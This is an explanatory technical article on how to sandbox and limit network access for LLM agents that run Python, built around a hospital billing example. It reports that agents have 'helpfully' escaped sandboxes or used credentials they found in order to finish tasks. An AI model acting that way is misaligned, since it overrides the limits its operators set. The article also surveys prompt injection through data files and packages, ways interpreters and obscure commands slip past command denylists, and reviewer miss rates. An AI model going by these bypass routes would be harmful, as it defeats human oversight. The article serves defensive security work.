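# Sandboxing and egress controls for LLM agents that run Python code

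## How an agent runs code and where limits can be placed

A large language model produces text. An agent is a language model that calls tools, which are ordinary programs that search the web, edit a file or run a command. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. For many agents the most useful tool is one that runs code, often in Python. With Python, an agent can clean a table, fit a statistical model or query a database without anyone having to build a separate tool for each job.

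The same generality creates a security problem. A Python program can open files, start other programs and contact other computers as freely as the person whose account it runs under, unless something outside the program limits it. Defenders rely mainly on two controls, both enforced from outside the agent's code. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code running in it can do. Egress control restricts which outside addresses the code may contact. Each control acts at a particular point between the model's output and its effect on a machine.

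### From a tool call to a system call

The model does not execute anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the developer gives the model a schema for each tool, which states the tool's name and the arguments it takes. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request with those arguments filled in. Another program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model never receives the tool's implementation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes tool calling as the step that turns a model's loose suggestions into calls a machine can execute. For a tool that runs commands, the argument can be a single line or an entire program.

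The program that receives the tool call is called the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes a mature harness as one that turns the model's output into an explicit command, checks it against permissions, and rejects or revises it if it is not permitted. The harness can also include approval gates, where it pauses until a person accepts or refuses the command. After the tool runs, the harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools or the harness reaches a step limit. The tools may run on the developer's own machines or on the model provider's servers, as Anthropic's code-execution tool does. Where they run determines whose computer is at risk.

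When the harness accepts a request to run Python, the operating system starts an interpreter, the program that executes the code. A running program is called a process, and every process belongs to a user account. Linux identifies the account by numeric user and group IDs, which the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses to determine what the process can access. When a process starts another, the child process inherits copies of these IDs, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*. Any program a script starts, directly or through another program, therefore normally has the permissions of the original account.

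Each child process also gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, as the manual page *environ(7)* states, whether or not it needs them. These are named strings that a program receives when it starts, and operators often use them to pass in passwords and access keys.

A process can do arithmetic and rearrange its own memory without help, but for almost anything else, such as reading a file or opening a connection, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Programs usually make these calls through library functions that wrap them, as *syscalls(2)* notes, and Python's standard library offers many ways to make them. The kernel checks each request against the process's IDs and any other rules that apply, then grants or refuses it.

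### A data-analysis agent at a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to check laboratory bills. Every month an outside laboratory sends a spreadsheet of tests and prices, and an analyst asks the agent to compare it with the hospital's records and list the discrepancies. The records are in a database whose password is stored in an environment variable. Python cannot read the spreadsheet's format without an extra package, so the agent also needs access to a package registry, a public server from which an installer downloads third-party code.

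The hospital is a made-up example, but its needs are common. In the experiments of *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), models started with a Python interpreter and a few scientific libraries and had to install any other tools themselves. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agent code, includes package registries among the services that agents legitimately need to reach.

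In one possible run, the model requests the first rows of the spreadsheet, and the harness returns them as text. The model then writes a script and requests two commands, one to install the missing package and one to run the script. The harness checks each command and starts a process for it under the analyst's account. The installer connects to the registry and writes the package to disk. The interpreter starts and imports the package, whose code then runs in the same process as the script, with the same permissions. The script opens the spreadsheet, takes the password from its environment, connects to the database and writes a report. These actions reach the kernel as a series of small requests to open a path, connect to an address or write bytes. Finally, the script prints a short summary, which the harness passes back to the model.

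The hospital may also route traffic through a proxy, which makes network connections on a program's behalf and can refuse them. In that case, five components each handle part of this run, and the information available to each is very different.

| Component | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The analyst's request, the spreadsheet rows, the script, the printed summary | Anything the processes did without printing it |
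| Harness | The request, every tool call, the results of earlier steps | The separate file and network operations behind one command |
| Interpreter | The script, the package's code, the password | The request that led to the script |
| Kernel | Each system call, the account behind it, the file or address concerned | The purpose of the call |
| Proxy | The destination of each connection sent through it | The task, and usually the content if the connection is encrypted |

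Going down the table, information about an action's purpose disappears and information about its effects increases. This limits what rules at each layer can check. The kernel can refuse a connection with certainty, but it cannot determine whether the data being sent is a bill or a patient list. *Sandlock* points out that the software around the sandbox usually has information about which tool is running, what the previous step did, and whether the current sub-task had any reason to start another process. OpenAI reports that its security staff face this gap when they monitor Codex, the company's coding agent. Conventional logs record that a process started or a file changed but leave the staff to work out why, so OpenAI also collects the harness's record of prompts, approvals and tool results.

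### Four reasons to distrust the code

The hospital's script could do harm without anyone at the hospital wishing it, and there are at least four ways this could come about.

The simplest is a mistake by the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission system for the company's coding agent, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The equivalent at the hospital would be an agent running a script that "cleans" the billing table in the live database instead of a test copy.

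A second is prompt injection, in which the agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The laboratory's spreadsheet could carry such instructions, since its cells enter the model's context as text beside the analyst's request. Pirch and colleagues argue that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions when the two are mixed. Even if the laboratory is not hostile, someone may have tampered with its files.

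Harmful code can also come from a package that the script imports. *Sandlock* assumes that an attacker may influence code in the sandbox, and it lists package scripts alongside downloaded files, tool outputs and generated commands. This case differs from the others because the model may have done nothing wrong. It may have written a correct script and imported a library with a plausible name, but the library contains harmful code that neither the model nor the analyst has read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that an outside resource can carry both hostile code and hostile instructions. Checking signatures and pinning versions helps against hostile code but does little against hostile instructions.

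Last, the model may go beyond what its user permitted in order to complete its task. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but uses a credential it happened to find or deletes something in its way. Anthropic also reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic lists a model pursuing its own goal as a separate case, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

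These four causes can be hard to tell apart before acting, because they can produce the same system calls. A connection that sends patient data to an unknown server can look identical whether it was caused by a spreadsheet cell, a package or a model exceeding its task. Limits on access work without identifying the cause. Anthropic argues that if a credential never enters the sandbox, no code inside can send it out. OpenAI applies this idea in the cloud version of Codex, where secrets are available during environment setup and removed before the agent begins work, according to *Agent approvals & security*. The hospital cannot simply copy this, since its script needs the database, but it can limit the possible harm by giving the agent a database account that can only read the billing records.

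### Where a limit can sit

A limit can be placed in the model's training, the harness, the interpreter, the kernel, a virtual machine or the network. Wherever it is placed, a limit is enforced if the code under it can neither ignore nor alter it. Otherwise it is advisory and works only as long as the program respects it. The reference monitor, an older and stricter version of this test, is a set of requirements for the part of a system that controls access. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a control from the US government's catalogue that requires this part to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The third condition is included because a limit may be in the right place and still have flaws.

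Training and instructions affect which scripts the model tends to write, but Anthropic states explicitly that they do not limit what it can do. On a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on single attempts, but 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Written rules are even weaker. Pirch and colleagues studied agents that keep their guidelines, including security rules, in text files that the model reads, and they point out that later text in the conversation can override them. Training the model also has no effect on the code in a malicious package.

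The next place to set limits is the harness, which has approval gates and often a command filter that checks a command's text and then allows it, blocks it or flags it for approval. A script cannot reverse a decision the harness made before the script existed. But the harness checks only once per tool call, and the script may then make thousands of system calls that never pass through it, so the harness fails the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. It can also fail the other requirement, that the script be unable to tamper with it. If the harness runs under the same account as the script and keeps its settings where that account can write, the script can change the rules for the next command. OpenAI's documentation states that Codex's default sandbox makes the agent's own configuration folder in the workspace read-only. This prevents a script from changing the settings there.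 The same document distinguishes two settings that users easily confuse. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval.

A limit inside the interpreter, such as one that removes certain modules, applies while the script runs. But it runs in the same process as the code it limits, so that code may be able to undo it.

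The kernel can enforce rules that the script cannot ignore or alter, unless the kernel has a flaw or the script runs under an account with administrator rights. The script needs a system call to access a file or the network, and the kernel keeps its rules in memory that an ordinary process cannot write to. These rules can also cover the whole process tree. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when Codex runs a command, the operating system starts it with reduced permissions and every descendant process stays inside the same boundary.

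A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and it adds a boundary outside that kernel. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork runs in a virtual machine, while the user's passwords stay on the real one. Anthropic says two of the design's six main isolation mechanisms would hold even if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

Limits on the network are harder to classify because a proxy can be either advisory or enforced, depending on whether the code has another route to the internet. Wiesen describes an early prototype that used environment variables to point programs at a proxy address where nothing answered. Programs that honoured the variables could not connect, but any program that opened its own connection could, so Wiesen calls the measure advisory. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox's only channel to the internet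 leads to a proxy outside the sandbox, which Anthropic uses to restrict the domains a process can reach. Closing off every other route requires the kernel, a virtual machine or a firewall.

An agent's code runs unsandboxed when no enforced limit applies to its process beyond the ordinary permissions of the user account, even if the harness reads every command and the model is well trained. Wiesen describes Codex as starting this way, with all of a real user's permissions, before any sandbox applies. The hospital's script could therefore access every file the analyst can open, the password-protected database, and any address inside or outside the hospital that the analyst's machine can reach.

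## What Python's standard library can reach without a sandbox

An unsandboxed Python script can use the rights of its user account with only the standard library, the collection of importable modules that comes with Python. Four of these modules provide most of a script's access to the machine: os handles files and settings, subprocess runs other programs, socket opens network connections, and ctypes calls compiled code. All four have everyday uses, and an analyst's script may depend on all of them without the analyst knowing, because the packages it imports use them.

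### The four modules

The os module is Python's general interface to the operating system. Scripts use it to list folders, rename or delete files, look up settings and access environment variables. According to Python's *os* documentation, the interpreter copies these variables into a table when it first loads the module, usually during start-up. A password that an operator passes in an environment variable is therefore available before the first line of the agent's script runs. The module can also start programs and send signals to other processes, for instance to stop them. Linux normally lets a process signal any other process running under the same account, including the harness if it runs under that account.

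The subprocess module starts other programs, passes them input and collects their output. A script might use it to call a file converter or Git. The new program can be anything the account is allowed to execute, written in any language. Python's *subprocess* documentation explains that the caller can replace the environment variables that the new process would otherwise inherit. Defenders can use this option in a Python harness to start the agent's interpreter with only a short list of variables.

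Python's socket module opens network connections. Its functions correspond almost one for one to the operating system's networking calls, so a script can download a file without running a program such as curl. A rule meant to limit network access may list only programs of that kind, and so would not cover the script. Most scripts that use socket do so indirectly, by importing a module that fetches web pages or sends email.

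Besides internet addresses, Python's socket module can connect to Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine, and on some systems to a channel between a virtual machine and its host. A firewall that filters internet traffic does not cover these. For example, Docker, which runs software in isolated packages called containers, takes commands over a Unix socket, and in its standard setup anyone who can send it commands can gain administrator rights over the machine.

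The ctypes module calls functions in compiled libraries, usually ones written in C. It lets a script use an existing library, such as the driver for a laboratory instrument, without a specially written Python adapter. Python's *ctypes* documentation warns that the module bypasses the language's safety mechanisms, gives access to the process's memory and allows arbitrary native code to run, meaning instructions that the processor executes directly. Code that uses ctypes may therefore be able to change a limit that exists only in the interpreter's memory. It does not bypass the kernel in the same way, since native code also depends on system calls.

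Very little of this is visible to a command filter. When an agent saves a script and then runs it, the filter checks only the command, which contains the names of the interpreter and the script. It does not check the script's text, even though that text passed through the harness when the agent saved it. The code of an imported package never passes through the harness. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that the harness also has no visibility into what a subprocess does once it is running.

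One difficulty is that a defender wants to protect a file or a server, but a filter can only accept or refuse commands. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that tried to keep part of its code away from a coding agent using rules of this kind. In seven weeks the harness refused 64 commands, 54 of which were chains of several commands on one line. Only one command in each chain contained a guarded word, but the harness refused the harmless commands along with it. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) formalizes the distinction by defining an operation as a function from one host state to another, separate from the command that carries it out.

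The table assumes that the agent has already saved its script and that the command merely runs it.

| Module | Ordinary use | What it gives access to | What a command filter sees | Outside layer that can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| os | Listing folders, renaming files, looking up settings | Files open to the account, environment variables, the account's other processes | The script's name | Kernel rules on files and processes; a separate user account; a harness that passes on only selected variables |
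| subprocess | Running a converter or Git | Any program the account may execute | The script's name, but none of the programs it starts | Kernel rules that cover the whole process tree |
| socket | Downloading data, querying a database | Internet addresses, internal services, local channels | The script's name, and no network tool | A firewall, or a proxy with every other route closed; for local channels, file permissions or a separate machine |
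| ctypes | Using an existing C library | Compiled code and the memory of the process | The script's name | Kernel rules on system calls; a virtual machine |

*Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, combines several of the layers in the last column, using rules that don't refer to Python modules. The agent runs under a dedicated account without administrator rights and can write only to its workspace, temporary storage and a few directories that the harness needs. All its network traffic has to go through a proxy, and a firewall rule tied to the agent's account rejects connections that bypass it, including those from child processes.

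### Why removing a module leaves the rights in place

Importing a module does not give a process any new rights. For example, the os module has a function that changes which groups a process belongs to. Any script can call it, but according to Python's documentation, the operation is typically available only to the superuser, the administrator account on Unix systems. If an ordinary account makes the call, the kernel rejects it and Python reports an error.

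The same import can also do much less on another platform, because its abilities depend on what the underlying system supports. WebAssembly is a format for running programs inside a host program such as a web browser. Python runs there too, but according to Python's documentation, large parts of `os` are missing or behave differently, a script cannot start other processes, and `socket` does not work.

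The modules use rights that the process already holds, and a script can usually use each right in more than one way. It can read and write files with open(), a built-in function that needs no import. Python's developers wrote subprocess to replace older functions in os for starting programs, but the older functions are still available. The os module is also hard to remove, since the interpreter normally loads it during start-up.

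Third-party packages add to the overlap, because many of them contain compiled code that makes its own system calls. Psycopg, a widely used PostgreSQL package for Python, opens its connections through a C library, so a script without the socket module could still reach the database. Anyone trying to block modules from inside the interpreter has to deal with all of these routes without breaking the packages the agent needs.

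Removing the resource is often simpler. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested this with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had five tools, including one for shell commands. When the environment variables contained secrets, these appeared in the agent's output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, they appeared in none of ten, as expected. More usefully, the agent completed its task in all twenty runs, so it had not needed the secrets. This was one model in one artificial scenario, and Goel presents it as an illustration, not as an estimate of how often such leaks happen.

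Goel describes the secrets in that experiment as part of the agent's ambient authority, meaning the powers that code has because of where it runs. This authority comes from the user account, any credentials the process can read, and the machine's position on the network. Network position matters because some internal services accept requests from any machine that can connect to them.

Credentials can extend a process's powers beyond the machine it runs on. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, observes that coding agents log in to outside services with the same bearer secrets as people do. These are access tokens, API keys and similar strings that work for whoever presents them, and they are commonly stored where the model, its subprocesses and any malware on the machine can read them. A script that can read such a string can usually copy it, and unless the service adds its own checks,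 the copy works from another computer long after the script has ended. Ganesan proposes giving agents hardware-bound keys, which leave no shared secret to copy. Most existing services still accept copyable secrets, so what a process can do depends heavily on which credentials it can read on its machine.

### What different machines expose

A developer's laptop tends to hold the widest variety of secrets. NVIDIA's security team reports that developers' machines commonly contain API keys in environment variables, cloud credentials in a settings folder, tokens in project files, and SSH keys for logging in to other computers. The agent may also need its own key to contact the company that runs its model, and *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a hostile agent could send that key to somebody else.

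The laptop also holds the developer's other work. User accounts separate different people's files but not one person's projects, so an agent working on one client's code can open the code of every other client. If the laptop is connected to the company's private network, the agent's script can contact internal services such as a wiki, a code repository or a test database. Test databases on the laptop itself may have no password, because nobody expected anyone but the developer to connect.

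Scripts can do harm by writing files as well as by reading them. An ordinary account can usually change its own settings files, and some of these contain commands that run automatically whenever the user opens a terminal. NVIDIA says the operating system must block writes outside the agent's workspace, partly because changes to such files remain in effect after the agent has finished. If a sandboxed script can write to these files, it may leave behind code that later runs outside the sandbox.

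A build server automatically compiles, tests and often releases software whenever a programmer submits a change. It holds few or no personal files, but misuse of its credentials can do more damage. A server that publishes packages needs a token for the package registry, and one that updates a live website needs permission to change that site. A build server may also store the source code of many projects, and logs that sometimes contain tokens by accident.

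An agent can use a build server's privileges without running on it. Goel describes an agent in a properly sandboxed container that is allowed to start build jobs. Those jobs run elsewhere, with production credentials, wider network access and the right to deploy. If the agent can also write the scripts that the jobs execute, it can use those privileges, and the limits on its own container do not apply to the jobs. Goel calls this privilege amplification. A defender's inventory therefore has to include every machine the agent can instruct, as well as the one where its interpreter runs.

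A rented cloud machine can give a script broad access even if it stores no passwords. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google run a metadata service, a small internal web service that gives each machine information about itself. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, an operator can assign a machine a role, which is a named set of permissions such as reading a particular file store. Software on the machine then gets temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, as AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains. AWS replaces these credentials regularly, so a stolen copy eventually stops working, but a process still running on the machine can request new ones.

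The metadata service spares programmers from storing long-lived keys, but it cannot distinguish a trusted program from an agent's script. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* says that authentication does not protect the metadata, and that potentially any software running on the machine can view it. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* says that any process that can query the service's address has access to all the values in it. The user account, which controls much of what a program can reach on a laptop, does not limit this access unless someone adds a rule based on it.

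On Google's cloud, requests to the metadata service and its replies never leave the physical computer that hosts the rented machine, so a firewall at the edge of a company's network cannot stop them, however strict it is about outside addresses. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests local firewall rules, which can block some or all of the processes on a machine from reaching the service. An operator could also assign the machine a role with very few permissions, or no role if the task does not need one.

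### What the hospital's script could reach

Even the hospital's simple billing script uses almost everything described above: files, an environment variable, a separate program for the installer, network connections and, quite possibly, compiled code in the database driver. A defender who tried to make the script safe by removing modules would also remove what it needs to do its job.

The analyst's account gives the script access to much more than it needs. On an ordinary office computer, this probably includes past reports, spreadsheets that colleagues exported from the patient database, and the department's shared folders. The analyst may also have saved logins for other hospital systems, and the computer can contact internal machines unrelated to billing, such as the appointments server. The script will probably touch none of this in a normal month. But if the laboratory's spreadsheet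 contains hidden instructions, or the downloaded package is malicious, an attacker can reach all of it without exploiting any flaw in Python or the operating system.

The hospital could move the job to a rented cloud machine, which has no old reports or shared folders. That would be an improvement, but the hospital would need a new inventory of what the script can reach. If the IT department reuses a role it created for backups, the script could obtain credentials for the store that holds copies of patient records, which the analyst's own account may never have had access to. Running the job monthly on the hospital's build server would be convenient, but it would put the script on the same machine as the credentials that update the hospital's live software.

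A separate account, a clean environment and a role with no permissions would remove most of these extras on any of the three machines, but not the database password, which the job needs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of the risks of coding agents, notes that sandboxes can protect the host but may not prevent misuse of a remote service through legitimate credentials. If the password belongs to a database account that can read every patient's file, the script can too, even from inside a well-built sandbox, over a connection that the hospital has good reason to allow. Only the database can block that query, so the script still needs a restricted database account.

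## Why filtering commands does not limit what a program does

A command filter allows or blocks a command based on its text before it runs, but except in simple cases, the text alone doesn't determine how the command will affect files, credentials and networks.

### How three lists sort commands

A typical filter has three lists. The denylist contains commands the agent may never run, and the allowlist contains commands it may run without asking. All other commands are on an implicit ask list and go to a reviewer, usually the user but sometimes a second language model. *One Goal, Many Commands*, by Chuyang Chen and Zhiqiang Lin, describes this arrangement as common among terminal agents. Users can normally edit the lists, and some products let them add to the allowlist during a session by choosing not to be asked again.

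Suppose the hospital's filter forbids the usual commands for deleting files and permits the Python interpreter. The agent asks to install the spreadsheet package. That command matches neither the denylist nor the allowlist, so the harness shows it to the analyst, who approves it. The agent then asks to run its script. That command matches the allowlist, so the harness starts the interpreter immediately. If the agent had tried to delete a file with one of the usual commands, the harness would have refused, and the model could have tried something else.

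Products differ in how they treat a command that matches conflicting rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's documentation. Docker's tool for running agents gives allow rules priority over ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions* documentation. A command that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore requires the user's approval in Claude Code but normally runs without a prompt in Docker's tool. Codex applies the strictest decision among all the matching rules, according to OpenAI.

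The harness has to parse a command line before it can compare it with any rules, because one line may join several commands or wrap a command in another that only sets a time limit. Claude Code splits joined commands and strips certain wrappers. It runs a joined line without asking only if every part is permitted, and it refuses the line if any part is forbidden. It also applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules. If a command begins by setting an environment variable, a deny rule still applies, but an allow rule applies only if Anthropic considers the variable safe.

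The harness must also parse the command line in the same way as the shell, the program that interprets it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions, requires a harness to approve a command only when it has parsed the command exactly as the shell will. Joshi's own harness did not meet this requirement.

### Commands and operations

Perfect parsing would not solve the main problem, which Chen and Lin state formally. They define a deny rule *r* as a function that takes a command *c* and its arguments *a*, such as options and file names, and returns true or false. The rule blocks the command when *r*(*c*, *a*) is true, and a denylist blocks a command when at least one of its rules does.

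An operation *o*, in contrast, maps one state of the host to another. A command performs *o* if it takes the host from state *s* to state *o*(*s*). For example, deleting the hospital's billing file takes the host from a state in which the file exists to one in which it does not. A denylist blocks an operation fully if it blocks every command on the host that can perform it, and incompletely if it blocks some of those commands but not all.

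Many commands with different names and different system calls can produce the same change of state. A rule that matches one of them does not apply to the others.

Conversely, the same command can perform different operations at different times. A rule depends only on *c* and *a*, but the result also depends on *s*, which includes the contents of any script the command names. If the agent rewrites its script between two runs of the same command, *r*(*c*, *a*) stays the same, even though the first run may print the billing table and the second may erase it.

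### How incomplete real denylists are

To measure the problem, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects. The lists were written for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or owner.

The commands on a Linux machine can do too many things to work out by hand, so Chen and Lin built ShellSieve. It gives a language model the documentation for one command and asks which of the seven operations that command could perform alone. It then runs each suggestion in a sandbox with new test files and checks the effect. To test for reading, for example, it puts a random token in a file and looks for the token in the command's output. If a suggestion fails, the model receives the error message and can try to repair the suggestion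 up to five times. Only suggestions that pass this check can count as gaps in a denylist. ShellSieve also applies this procedure to the commands that a denylist blocks, to estimate what the list's writer wanted to prevent.

Most lists meant to block an operation missed at least one command that performs it. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. Lists from popular projects sometimes did better, but only 11 lists came from projects with at least a thousand GitHub stars.

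To block everything it was meant to block, a list of blocked commands would need 180 more commands on average and 603 in the worst case. Fully blocking file reads would take 217 more on average, while blocking permission changes would take only three. Some of these commands also have ordinary uses, so a complete list would stop legitimate work.

Chen and Lin found that less widely installed commands were more likely to be gaps, which suggests that the lists' writers did not know about them. Commands that can perform several of the operations were gaps in a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. Chen and Lin infer that writers leave versatile commands off their lists because they need to use them. That is plausible, but a command that can perform more operations also has more chances to be a gap.

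The study leaves out network operations, such as uploading a file, and it used one standard installation of Debian Linux. The model probably missed some routes, so the true number of gaps is likely higher. Chen and Lin inferred the list writers' aims from the rules instead of asking the writers. Some may only have wanted to catch an agent's mistakes, and an incomplete list can be good enough for that. The paper gives the number of lists as 1,731 in one passage and 1,709 elsewhere, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

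Professional developers have the same difficulty. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a utility included in all the common versions of Linux. They reported the omission to Anthropic. Anthropic had already written, in describing how Claude Code handles such commands, that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

### When the permitted command starts a program

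ShellSieve looked for single commands that perform a forbidden operation. Even a complete list of such commands would not help much once a filter permits an interpreter. Python can delete files and open connections through its standard library without issuing another command for the harness to check.

NVIDIA's security team considers all application-level controls insufficient because the harness cannot monitor or control a subprocess once it starts. Attackers exploit this to reach a restricted tool through a permitted one. NVIDIA therefore recommends operating-system limits, which apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

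In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the agent's built-in file tools and the file commands that the harness recognises. According to Anthropic, it does not cover a Python script that opens the file itself.

Test runners, which find and execute a project's tests, raise the same problem but look more harmless. An agent that fixes software has to run tests often, so a user has good reason to permit the command. But tests are programs, and anyone who can change the project's code, including the agent, can usually change its tests.

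Many users let their coding agents run an interpreter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of active Claude Code command-line users had an allow rule for an interpreter such as Python with any arguments. Another 5% allowed every shell command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" outside its sandbox.

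*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested attacks in which the harm lies inside a program that the agent runs. It combined 85 harmful goals with ordinary programming tasks and delivered each goal in four ways: through a prompt injection, a deceptive tool, a malicious script already on the machine, or a test that did damage when the agent ran it. Without a defence, 99.41% of the 340 attacks succeeded.

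In one case, a tool checked a software patch as advertised but also deleted a system file. A defence based on handwritten rules allowed this call and blocked seven harmless ones. Joos and Pradel's defence, which uses a language model to judge system calls before the kernel carries them out, reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. They designed the attacks for the experiment, so 99.41% is not an estimate of everyday risk. But the result supports NVIDIA's argument, because the deletion was visible in the system calls but not in the tool call.

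### Why reading the script is not enough

The harness could also read the script that the command runs. This would catch some harmful scripts, but no procedure can judge every program correctly. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, applies to properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can read every program and always determine correctly whether it has the property.

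The same reasoning applies to effects such as deleting a file. If a checker could always tell whether a script would delete the billing file, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. A script could run that program on simulated files and then delete the real billing file, so the deletion would happen only if the program finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether any given program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

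The theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory. On a real machine with a time limit, one could in principle settle the question by running the program and watching what it does, but this is of little use to a filter that must approve or reject the program before it runs.

Rice's theorem still allows useful checkers. A checker can be right about many programs, including most short scripts. It can also refuse everything it cannot prove safe, although it will then refuse some harmless programs. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking agents' commands, handles ordinary commands with fast fixed rules and passes ambiguous ones to a model. It does not try to detect harm spread over several commands. The theorem also allows limits on a running program, because the kernel can permit or deny access when a script tries to open a file, without having to predict the attempt.

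In practice, missing information may matter more than the theorem. What the hospital's script does depends on the laboratory's spreadsheet, the database's replies and the code of the package it imports, none of which is in the script's text.

### Stricter allowlists

Replacing the denylist with a short allowlist of commands that cannot run other code is harder than it appears. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the filters of eight coding agents, using a policy that permitted only commands for inspecting files. All eight approved some commands that wrote files or started other programs, because utilities that people think of as read-only have options with those effects. Some filters also split the input into commands at different points than the shell did. Li counted 171 public security advisories about ways to bypass command approval from July 2025 to October 2026, of which 113 concerned a single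 open-source agent.

Li then built a stricter filter, ShellPlan. It accepts only part of the shell's language and starts approved programs directly, so no shell interprets the text a second time. It specifies the allowed options for each of 20 utilities and sends any command that starts an interpreter to a reviewer.

ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. In trials with ten models, none of 90 attacks succeeded, compared with 62 without a filter. The number of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 93 out of 100 to 74. Smaller models accounted for most of the drop, and the six most capable models completed 56 of their 60 tasks.

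A strict allowlist can therefore work for an agent that mainly inspects files. But Li's guarantee does not cover test runners and build tools, even if the operator permits them, and Li did not try to prevent permitted commands from reading files outside the project. The hospital's agent writes and runs a Python script, so ShellPlan would refer the agent's most important command to the analyst.

An operator can also remove the agent's shell tool. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names the whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the agent cannot send it any command, however the command is worded. But an agent with no tool for running code cannot do the hospital's job.

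### Approval by a person

Showing a command to a person helps only if the person examines it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August it reported 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

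The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may do better on their own machines. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval. Still, the decline within sessions fits NVIDIA's warning that approval becomes a habit.

Asking users for approval less often may help, and a sandbox allows this because commands inside it can run without approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they do scrutinise some requests.

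If an approval request shows only the command that runs the script, even a careful analyst has little information to judge it by. The analyst would also need to read the script and the package it imports. If the analyst chooses not to be asked again, the approval also covers any later changes to the script. NVIDIA recommends asking for new approval every time an action would cross the sandbox's limits.

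### Review by a second model

Several products now let a second model review commands in place of the user. In Claude Code, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations and tool output, so that misleading text in either cannot influence the decision. The reviewer can consider the contents of a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session. OpenAI's Auto-review judges requests to run something outside Codex's sandbox.

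The table shows how many dangerous actions each reviewer approved in its developer's own tests. The test sets differ too much to compare the products.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
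| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or sending data out | 0.7% |

In the tester study, the model did far better than people. In another evaluation, all 720 prompt-injection attempts failed against Claude models working with the reviewer. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so that evaluation gives little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

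*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested Claude Code's reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and found that it missed far more than Anthropic had reported in March. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* puts the miss rate at 81% across 128 scenarios. One cause was that Claude Code does not send edits to files inside the project for review. Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since March, but its published results do not include a repeat of this test.

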